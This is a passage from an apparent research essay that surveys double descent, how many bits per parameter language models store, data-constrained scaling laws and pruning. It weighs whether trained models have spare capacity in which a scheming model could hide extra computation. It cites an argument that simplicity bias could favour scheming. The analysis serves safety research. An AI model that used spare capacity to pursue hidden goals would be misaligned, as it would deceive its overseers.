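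Nakkiran and colleagues think that the peak requires a mismatch between the network and the task, and that wrong labels are one way to create it. The linear model with missing features supports this, since whatever it cannot represent acts as noise. Another experiment suggests that variance causes the peak in deep networks too. Combining the votes of five networks, each trained with its own random selection of wrong labels, reduced the error most near the threshold.

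Test error can follow the same curve as training time increases. With noisy labels, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose as the network began to fit the last training images, and fell again. Stopping at the first minimum did not always give the lowest test error. The experiments did not show double descent over training time on the correctly labelled datasets.

"Deep Double Descent" also includes translation experiments, which are closer to current language models. Six-layer transformers of different widths were trained for 80,000 steps, on about 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and on 200,000 English–French ones, without added noise. For both language pairs, the test loss was worst near the smallest model size that could fit the training data. Larger training sets moved this peak to larger models. Some models therefore did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000,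 because they could only just fit the larger set.

### Regularization can remove the peak

In all these translation runs, the peak vanished when each model stopped training at its best point. Early stopping is a form of regularization, which means it keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Under the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, there should be no peak because early stopping prevents an exact fit. They found one exception, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where a peak remained even with the best stopping time.

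The usual regularizer in linear regression is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the loss and works like weight decay. In the model with all features present, the best penalty for each ratio reduces the error from 9.0 to 1.6 at a ratio of 0.9 and from 10.5 to 2.0 at 1.1. At a ratio of 10, it reduces the error only from 4.61 to 4.59, because the minimum-norm weight vector is already short with so many features. For the model with missing features, Hastie and colleagues found that the error with a well-tuned penalty is lowest at a ratio of about 1, where the error without a penalty is highest.

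*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that for certain linear models with the best penalty, neither more data nor a larger model ever increases the test error. Tuning the penalty also reduced the peak in test error in neural networks. But the penalty has to suit the case. In the 2019 experiments, a convolutional network with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005 still showed double descent.

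This may explain why double descent is rare in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models' loss changes with their size. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) describe double descent as universal, including in large language models, but they mean training that reuses a finite dataset. The two statements are compatible because a model that sees most of its text only once has little opportunity to fit it exactly.

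Many large networks also have too few parameters, relative to their data, to be past the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, may take a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it have. Wilson says that language models are often not overparameterized relative to their data. For these models, the relevant threshold is where the training data exceed what the model can store.

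### Does the curve depend on how one counts parameters?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that in the models outside deep learning, the second descent comes from combining two different ways of adding parameters. Its clearest example is an experiment by Belkin and colleagues with decision trees, which sort examples into groups (leaves) and predict the average label of each. A single tree cannot usefully have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues added parameters beyond that point by averaging the predictions of more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves produced the familiar U-shaped error curve or one that levels off, while adding trees only reduced the error. They could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees earlier.

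The linear case works similarly, although the switch is harder to see. Once there are more features than the n training examples, the minimum-norm solution is identical to an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features, chosen without using the labels. Adding features improves these combinations but does not increase their number. Curth and colleagues again varied the two quantities separately, and alternating between them produced curves with several peaks. Some second descents occurred in models that never fit their training data exactly.

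They also propose a replacement for the raw number of parameters. Each of the models they study predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s₁(x) to sₙ(x) that depend on the new input x. The effective number of parameters is

n · average over new inputs of [s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²]

If a model averages the labels of the k nearest of n training examples, each label has a weight of 1/k, so the formula gives n/k effective parameters. With 1,000 training examples, a model that copies the single nearest label has 1,000 effective parameters, and one that averages the ten nearest has 100. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number of effective parameters, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

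Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the measure is more or less defined in terms of the error it is supposed to explain. The linear model supports their objection, because its effective number of parameters is n times the variance divided by σ². With 1,000 examples, the effective number is 1,000 for a model with 500 features, 10,000 for one with 1,100, and 111 for one with 10,000. These are the variances in the table multiplied by 1,000, so plotting the error against them puts the variance on the horizontal axis without explaining why it peaks.

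The experiments that move the peak do not depend on this measure and are the stronger part of the argument. They show that parameter count is a poor indicator of how flexible a model is. The second descent is still real, because a developer who adds parameters in the usual way will still see it.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to deep networks, which Curth and colleagues left out, and finds the same pattern on CIFAR-10. As networks grow past the threshold, the effective number of parameters keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones.

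### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson argues that double descent requires no new theory of generalization. A model flexible enough to fit anything can still generalize well if it has what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. His main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with each power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted model is that line, because using higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the model uses the higher powers to fit the data exactly. In his experiments, a penalized degree-15 polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, for every task and amount of data.

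An established bound makes this precise. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the trained network's function, given its design. The number of parameters does not appear. Take a network that fits 50,000 images perfectly, and let δ be 5%. If its function compresses to 8,000 bits, its error on new images is at most 24%. If K had to include every bit of 11.2 million parameters at 32 bits each, the bound would be about 5,000% and would guarantee nothing. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10.

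He also reports that, after training, larger networks can be compressed to smaller total sizes than smaller networks can. He attributes this to flat solutions, in which many parameters can change without raising the loss much. These take up a growing share of parameter space as networks grow, and they tend to be simple. He calls the underlying reason an open question. The bound does not answer it, because it guarantees that a compressible network generalizes but not that training will find one.

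Effective dimensionality, one of Wilson's supporting measures, is also in dispute. It counts the directions in which the loss curves steeply, and Wilson shows that it falls past the threshold in a ResNet-18 and in a linear model. Curth and colleagues had already objected to an earlier study's use of this measure, arguing that it does not fall in linear regression. They are right for isotropic features, because the n nonzero curvatures all grow as features are added, so the count rises towards n. The features in Wilson's linear example are all noisy copies of the label, so whether the measure falls seems to depend on the data.

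If Wilson is right about compression, large networks that fit their data have many surplus bits. His account also makes the choice between solutions depend on their simplicity. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has used double descent to argue that this preference for simpler solutions could favour scheming.

### A case where the second descent does not help

A preference for simple solutions helps only if the simplest fit to the training data is also right for new data. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* that this condition fails for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Training adds random noise to an image and adjusts the network to predict that noise. Each of the n training images appears with m different noise samples, where m is typically about 2,000.

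They trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces, and exactly solved a simpler model with random features. In the simpler model, the test loss starts to rise when model size reaches about n and peaks at around nm. Diffusion models of practical size therefore fall between these two points, where the loss is still rising. Past the peak, the loss falls again but levels off above its earlier minimum. The variance falls as in ordinary regression, while the bias keeps growing.

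The bias grows because the solution that best fits the training images works poorly on new ones. If a network trains on each image with unlimited samples of noise, it fits the training data best by turning every noisy picture back into one of the training images. Larger networks come closer to this solution, so they reproduce their training data instead of generating new faces. Early stopping reverses this result, and large networks then do better than unregularized ones of any size.

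### Whether the extra parameters do any work

The diffusion models trained without early stopping clearly used their additional parameters to memorize photographs. When a second descent lowers the error, it is harder to tell what the surplus parameters do.

The surplus in the averaged decision trees is both useful and redundant. In a forest of 1,000 trees, every tree contributes to every prediction, and averaging them reduces the variance, but removing any one tree would barely change the predictions. The improvement past the threshold comes from having many trees that do nearly the same job.

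In a minimum-norm regression with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, the training data leave 9,000 directions in weight space undetermined. These directions are the model's surplus, as in a lazy network. Gradient descent from zero leaves the weights at zero along all of them, so this kind of training would not put a second computation there.

Deep networks could resemble either case, or they could contain units that are idle on all training inputs, and we could not tell which from the test error.

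## Whether today's language models have capacity to spare

Most double-descent experiments use networks that are close to fitting all their training data or well past that point. Large language models usually fall far short of it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. Training normally uses most of the text only once. Such a model may have little capacity left over, which would undermine the second premise of the spare-room argument for scheming.

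### More text than parameters

Developers deliberately use such high ratios. The Chinchilla rule of Hoffmann and colleagues is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that current practice goes up to about 2,000, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that most open models exceed the Chinchilla ratio. Qwen3-0.6B, an extreme case, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, according to *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

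The formula behind the Chinchilla rule gives a rough idea of what limits a model. For N parameters and D tokens, each seen once, it predicts a loss of

E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β)

where E is the unpredictability that no model could remove. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, list the fitted constants as α = 0.339, N₀ = 49.1 million, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the size term is 0.18 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). At 20 tokens per parameter, the data term would be 0.26 nats, so a shortage of text would cost more than a shortage of parameters. With 15 trillion tokens, the data term drops to 0.07 nats, and the model's size costs it about two and a half times as much as its limited data.

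Doubling the number of parameters would lower the loss by about 0.04 nats. This suggests that capacity limits the model's performance, but it doesn't prove that the model uses all its parameters. A larger network may also do better because training finds good solutions more easily in it.

### How much a parameter can hold

Morris and colleagues measured storage directly by training models on random strings. A model can't predict such strings from general rules, so it can predict them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits.

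After training, the probabilities that the model assigns to the strings determine how many bits someone with access to the model would need to write them down. The amount memorized is

total information in the strings − bits still needed with the model's help

A fully memorized string contributes 704 bits, and a string the model was not trained on contributes none. The model's capacity is the largest total it reaches across all dataset sizes.

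The models had one to eight layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and they trained for a million steps. They memorized small datasets completely, but with larger datasets, the total amount memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings, which is 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over all models was around 3.6. These figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use them.

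Most of these experiments used 16 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Even at 16 bits, less than a quarter of the bits in the weights hold retrievable data, which helps explain why engineers can often store weights at lower precision without much harm.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. That is enough for 2.6 billion random tokens from the same vocabulary, or one for every 5,700 tokens in its training set. The model is therefore far from overparameterized relative to its data.

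Real text is easier to fit than random tokens, but the training data still holds far more information than the model can store. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimates the loss that several models would approach on web text as context grows. For a Llama model, the estimate is 2.35 nats, or 3.4 bits, per token. One parameter can therefore store roughly the unpredictable part of one token, so memorizing all 15 trillion tokens would take about 14 trillion parameters.

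When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, they also found double descent. Loss on new text was highest when the dataset held about as much information as the model could store, and it fell quickly as the dataset grew beyond that point. They suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns. Their extraction tests fit this explanation, since models trained on large datasets without duplicates completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Current language models are trained on far more text than they can store, so they are well past the peak in loss.

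### How much there is to learn from the text

Morris and colleagues put the 15 trillion tokens at about 7 TB on disk, almost 2,000 times the model's 3.6 GB. This comparison makes storage look scarcer than it is. Seven terabytes is less than half a byte per token, so it can't be the size of the plain text. The Llama estimate, equivalent to 0.76 bits per character, implies about 4.5 characters per token. The plain text would then take up about 67 TB, and near-perfect compression would reduce it to about 6.4 TB.

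Even the compressed text consists mostly of details that the model doesn't need to store. For example, a model can predict coin flips as well as possible by storing only the probability of heads, however many flips it has seen. Finzi and colleagues define the epiplexity of a dataset as the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed budget of computation. The total description includes both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The information outside the model is random relative to that budget.

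A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how far the loss was above its final value at each point in training. A model that learns nothing has a flat loss curve and an area of zero. If only the data term of the Chinchilla formula changes, the area after D tokens is

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

For 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 430 billion nats, or about 78 GB. That is only 0.04 bits per token, but about 22 times what the example model can hold. Storing it at 3.6 bits per parameter would require about 170 billion parameters.

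The estimate assumes a model of unlimited size with unlimited training computation, and what that model knows may have a shorter description. The true shortage could therefore be much smaller than a factor of 22, but it would have to be more than 20 times smaller before storage stopped being a constraint for this model.

### Storing facts

Random strings are artificial test data, and the figure for facts is lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in varied wording. There were 200 possible birth cities, for example, so the city carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. One person's details total about 48 bits, excluding the name.

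Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the names and details of about 3.8 million people. The rate was similar across model widths, depths and several designs, and storing the weights at 8 bits each did not reduce it.

When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A single pass through web data may expose a model to a well-known fact a million times in different words. For rare facts, however, too few exposures can limit what a model stores long before its weights are full.

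When seven out of eight training tokens were irrelevant text, which Allen-Zhu and Li call junk, the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. After 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful texts with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. In each case, the weights had room for the facts that the model did not learn.

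The results of Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, at first appear to contradict all these figures. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could perfectly learn a set of random facts, such as which entity has a given relation to another. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so doubling the number of facts added about two units of width. They conclude that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

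The largest experiment used 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each answer carries 14 bits, for a total of about 700,000 bits, and a network of width 19 was enough to store them. Its attention and feed-forward layers contain only 4,617 parameters, too few to store that much, so most of the information must be in the entity vectors. Each entity has its own vector of 19 trainable numbers, which adds 316,000 parameters in total. Counting all parameters, the network stores 2.2 bits per parameter.

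In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the network had far fewer vectors to store facts in and needed a width of 45. By my count, the two networks stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, respectively, so the total amount a network can store barely depends on where its parameters are.

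| Experiment | What the models learned | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 250 or more | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 | about 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably differ partly because the studies counted stored information differently. Basareh and colleagues required every answer to be right, while Morris and colleagues also counted partial knowledge that makes a string easier to predict. For the model with 8 billion parameters, 1 to 3.6 bits per parameter is 1 to 3.6 GB.

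All these measurements come from small models and artificial data, but they agree well enough that a capacity ten times higher in real models would be surprising.

### Rare facts in real models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether storage also limits models in actual use. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from widely known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. A model can't work out most answers from other knowledge. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation.

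Newer models did not know significantly more than older ones of the same size, but they were much better at reasoning. Li cites an estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months, so that a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on common benchmarks. If knowledge of obscure facts had followed the same trend, accuracy at constant size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which was not significantly different from zero.

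Li's explanation is that better methods can make a skill more compact but cannot shorten an arbitrary fact. This is consistent with models filling their capacity to store facts. However, limited exposure could produce a similar pattern if larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact. The test cannot distinguish a full model from one that has room but was trained on the fact too few times.

In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the total parameter count predicted factual recall better than the active count. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size, though it used 8.8% of its parameters per token. Developers can therefore add a lot of storage with little extra computation per token.

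### More features than dimensions

There is also limited room for the information passed between layers. A layer of width m represents its input as a list of m numbers, and researchers often describe a feature, such as the topic of a sentence, as a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to each other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer representing many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

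The simplest case of superposition is three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. The network reads each feature by projecting onto its direction. If only one feature is active, the readings are 1 for that feature and −½ for the other two. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the result is exactly right. If two features are active, each reads as ½ and the third as −1, which becomes zero, so the network underestimates both active features. Superposition works well as long as few features are active at the same time.

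Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the cost of this interference in a small model that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. With little superposition, the model represents the most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest. With strong superposition, it represents them all imperfectly. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between two of them is at least

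√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.015. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√m. The loss depends on the squared overlap, so it falls in proportion to 1/m.

Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and the models' losses followed the predicted relation with width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that later experiments with language models support this relation. A network with dimensions to spare could lower its loss by moving overlapping features apart, so strong superposition is a sign that representational room is scarce.

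A weakness of the argument is that a model's intermediate results need not all be as crowded as its token vectors. Any model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 has to let the vectors for different tokens overlap, whatever its other layers do. Superposition is also a soft limit, because a crowded layer can always represent another rarely active feature if it tolerates slightly more interference.

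### When text runs short

The high ratio of text to parameters may not last. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train language models grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Once developers run out of good new text, they can repeat what they have, enlarge the model, or do both. These options lead back towards networks that can memorize their training data.

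Kim and colleagues restricted training to 200 million tokens but did not limit computation. With the usual training recipe, repeating the text too many times raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay solved the problem, and larger models then always did better. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1.

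Combining several models helped even more. Kim and colleagues trained eight 300-million-parameter models from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They then trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate the eight, a method called distillation, using the original text and text that the eight models had generated.

| Models trained on 200 million tokens | Parameters | Loss |
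|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, at its best | up to 1.4 billion | 3.75 |
| One model, stronger weight decay | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Estimated limit for a single model of any size | unlimited | 3.43 |
| Eight models averaged | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| Student of the eight models | 300 million | 3.36 |

The student kept 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the parameters. Most of the parameters in the group of eight had helped to find a good function but weren't needed to compute it. The student also did much better than a model of the same size trained only on the text, so direct training had left part of that model's capacity unused. Even a student with a single teacher of its own size reached about 3.43. Too little data can thus leave a network with surplus capacity that measuring bits per parameter doesn't detect.

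Averaging worked better here than a single larger model. Vyas and colleagues had found the opposite, but their networks mostly saw their data only once or a few times. Kim and colleagues suggest that models trained repeatedly on the same text each learn different useful features, which a single model would miss.

Gao and colleagues confirm that the usual weight decay is too weak for repeated text. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. At a weight decay of 0.1, the loss on new text began to rise after about 28 passes. Raising weight decay to 0.5 prevented this and increased average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.0%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the average to 51.3%.

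### Scaling laws for repeated text

Two scaling laws from 2026 describe the change more generally. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, published in May, treat repeated tokens as new ones in the Chinchilla formula and then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P · R · N/U

where R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. The ratio N/U measures how large the model is compared with its data. A weight decay of 1.0 lowers the coefficient P by about 70%. On text that the model sees only once, the same weight decay raises the loss, so developers with plenty of new text have a reason to keep it weak.

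Large models can still be the best choice when text is scarce. For 500 million tokens and a fixed budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the original Chinchilla formula favours 700 million parameters and ten passes. The full version of the new law, which has four fitted constants in the penalty, favours 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger one had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is a measure of uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better.)

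With a somewhat larger budget and strong weight decay, the best model size was 2.5 billion parameters, or five per training token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of that size can hold 9 billion bits. Its training text would carry only 7.5 billion bits even if it consisted of random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The model is therefore overparameterized relative to its data in the strict sense, although four passes over the text would not be enough to memorize all of it.

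Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, published in July, instead estimate how much new text a repetition is worth. If a model repeats its text r times, the repetitions are worth

R* · (1 − e^(−r/R*))

times the original amount. The first repetitions are almost as good as new text, but the total can never exceed R*. The limit R* falls as models grow and as the number of tokens per parameter rises. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted formula gives a limit of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and 1.5 for one with 7 billion. Paraphrasing the text instead of repeating it helps small models but has almost no value for the larger one.

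For large models, then, repeating training text can delay a shortage of text but not remove it. Further computation has to go into more parameters or into methods such as averaging and distillation. Qin and colleagues trained no models with more than 600 million parameters, and most of Lovelace and colleagues' models had at most a billion, so both laws must be extrapolated to apply to leading models.

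### Storage, fit and computation

Storage is probably scarce in small models trained on a great deal of text, but the largest models may have a lot of it unfilled. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold 720 GB, about nine times the estimated 78 GB that can be learned from 15 trillion tokens. It would still lack many rare facts because it has seen them too few times, and it would not easily learn anything that takes hundreds of exposures.

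Fitting 15 trillion tokens exactly would take about 14 trillion parameters, more than any model in this range has. The results on double descent and lazy training that assume an exact fit therefore do not apply directly to ordinary pretraining. They become relevant when developers train large models on small datasets, but the best recipes for that case also use much stronger weight decay, which pushes surplus weights toward zero.

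None of these measurements counts serial steps. An ordinary transformer runs every token through all its layers, even tokens that are easy to predict, so a model whose storage is full can still have more steps than it needs. Li also describes how smaller models quickly matched the reasoning ability of older, larger ones. This suggests that the older models had many more parameters than their reasoning required, at least by the standards of later training methods.

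However, steps and storage can partly replace each other. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a simple grid of cells after 64 updates. Models that had to give the answer directly learned more and more patterns as their training budget increased. With enough computation, models that wrote out intermediate states did better, probably because they learned the short update rule and applied it repeatedly. The amount of information they had to store dropped abruptly. A model short of storage can therefore benefit from using its spare steps for its ordinary task, which would leave fewer for anything else.

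## Weights and layers that can be removed after training

Engineers make trained networks cheaper to run by removing parts of them and measuring how much worse they perform. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, quantization stores every weight with fewer bits, and layer removal deletes whole layers. These methods often remove a great deal with little loss in performance. This seems to support the second premise of the spare-room argument, that trained networks keep surplus capacity, although the removed parts may have been doing something before.

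### How compression works

To prune a network, engineers estimate how much each weight matters. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. A better estimate multiplies each weight by its gradient, because setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about that much. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.0005, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.002, so the smaller weight matters more. In a well-trained network, the gradients from different examples nearly cancel out, so *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) averages the absolute value of the gradient over small batches of text.

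The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values spanning the weights' range. Four bits allow 16 values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding shifts a weight by at most 0.067. Eight bits allow 256 values and reduce the largest shift to 0.004.

Engineers can delete a transformer layer because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. Deleting a layer removes its output from the total, but the later layers still receive an input of the right form.

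### Lottery tickets

If a network works with a fraction of its weights, training the small version from the start would seem to take less computation. In their lottery ticket experiment, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their initial values, and trained again. They repeated this many times, typically removing a fifth of the remaining weights each round.

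Frankle and Carbin trained a network with 266,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits. When they kept only 21% of the weights and retrained the network from the same starting values, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With 3.6% of the weights, it still did as well as the full network. When they gave the 21% network new random starting values instead, it took 2.5 times as long and was half a percentage point less accurate. They called the small networks with their original starting values "winning tickets" and conjectured that large networks train easily because they contain more possible tickets.

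Later work weakened this explanation. In larger networks, resetting the weights to their initial values usually fails, and experimenters have to use values from slightly later in training. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) notes that tickets are not known to exist in general at random initialization, only after the full network has trained briefly. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that a ticket starts in the region that leads to the pruned network's solution and then relearns almost the same function. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, conclude that nobody could have found the existing tickets without first training the full network.

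A ticket's pattern of connections can be reused with other starting values if the neurons are matched up first. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) reordered the pattern to fit a new random start, which significantly improved accuracy on new data. They still had to train the full network to get the pattern.

### Why sparse networks get stuck

The usual test case for training sparse networks from scratch is ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues compared several ways of training it with 80% of its weights missing:

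| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 76.8% |
| Lottery ticket, with weights from step 5,000 of full training | 75.8% |
| Sparse network whose connections change during training | 74.4% |
| Smaller ordinary network with about as many weights | 72.0% |
| Sparse network with fixed connections and a random start | 70.6% |

Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, investigated why the last method does so badly. Gradually pruning a full network to the same 80% sparsity reduces accuracy very little, so a good sparse solution exists. The loss falls steadily along a straight line from a random sparse starting point to that solution, but gradient descent does not follow this line and reaches a worse solution.

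They then looked for a path from the worse solution to the good one. On the straight line between them, the loss rises as high as in an untrained network. Curved paths that used only the sparse network's own weights also crossed a region of higher loss. When the paths could also use the missing weights, they consistently found ones where the loss was much lower and fell along almost the entire path. Such a path may still exist within the sparse network, but it would have to be more complicated.

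The result resembles the case of the student networks that could escape a poor minimum with one extra neuron. In both cases, the extra parameters provide directions in which the loss can fall, but the final function doesn't need them. In *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) likewise infer from the success of pruning that many redundant parameters are there to help optimization.

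Training may not require all these parameters at once. The sparse network with changing connections never uses more than a fifth of the weights at a time. It regularly drops its smallest weights and adds connections with large gradients. With five times as many training steps, it can match the full network. Trying many different weights during training therefore seems to matter more than having them all at the end.

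### Training large, then compressing

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) recommend training a large model and then compressing it heavily. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa with 3 to 24 layers and widths from 256 to 1,536, each for a million seconds, then adapted them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models learned faster, even counting the extra time per step. They also lost less accuracy when compressed, so for most memory budgets, a large, heavily compressed model was more accurate than a small, lightly compressed one. Pruning 30–40% of the weights and storing the rest at 6 to 8 bits worked particularly well.

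Rounding and pruning also changed the weights of larger models less, which suggests that larger models have more surplus, but this surplus was for a single task, not general use.

### How much of a language model can go

How much pruning worsens a general-purpose language model depends strongly on how much of the model engineers remove. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports results for LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text. The table shows these results, converted from perplexity to loss, beside the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for a model that started with the reduced number of parameters.

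| Weights removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Predicted rise for a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.68 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 5.72 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 30% | 5.82 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 40% | 6.08 | 0.068 | 0.035 |

The comparison is rough because the formula describes other models and text, but it suggests that the first 20% or so of the weights removed contributed less than average. By 40%, pruning does more damage than the smaller size alone would explain, because the remaining weights were trained to work with the removed ones. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests from 60.4% to 55.3%.

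Removing more than half of a model's weights requires retraining. Randrianantenaina and colleagues prune in up to 32 stages and adjust a small share of the remaining weights after each stage. In LLaMA-2-7B, they adjust about 1.2% of the model's weights. Removing 50% of the weights raises perplexity from 5.47 to 6.66. The table shows the results of removing more.

| Weights removed | Perplexity, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion | Accuracy, 13 billion |
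|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 70% | 10.99 | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| 80% | 14.17 | 44.5% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 20.98 | 38.8% | 41.9% |

These accuracies overstate how well the pruned models work, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. When the experimenters simply removed the smallest 90% of the weights, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose to 48,000, yet it still got 32.8% of the answers right. With that score as the baseline for guessing, the carefully pruned model keeps about 60% of the original model's advantage at 70% sparsity and 22% at 90%. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) found a similar problem with Qwen3-14B, where the method with the best average accuracy at 90% sparsity produced a model with infinite perplexity.

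Removing weights again harms larger models less. Removing 90% of them raised the loss on web text by 0.87 nats for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.80 for the one with 13 billion and 0.66 for the one with 70 billion. *D²Prune* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-70B scored higher on multiple-choice tests after half its weights were removed. Either the model did not need those weights for these tests, or the tests are too coarse to measure the damage.

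### Whether longer training leaves less to remove

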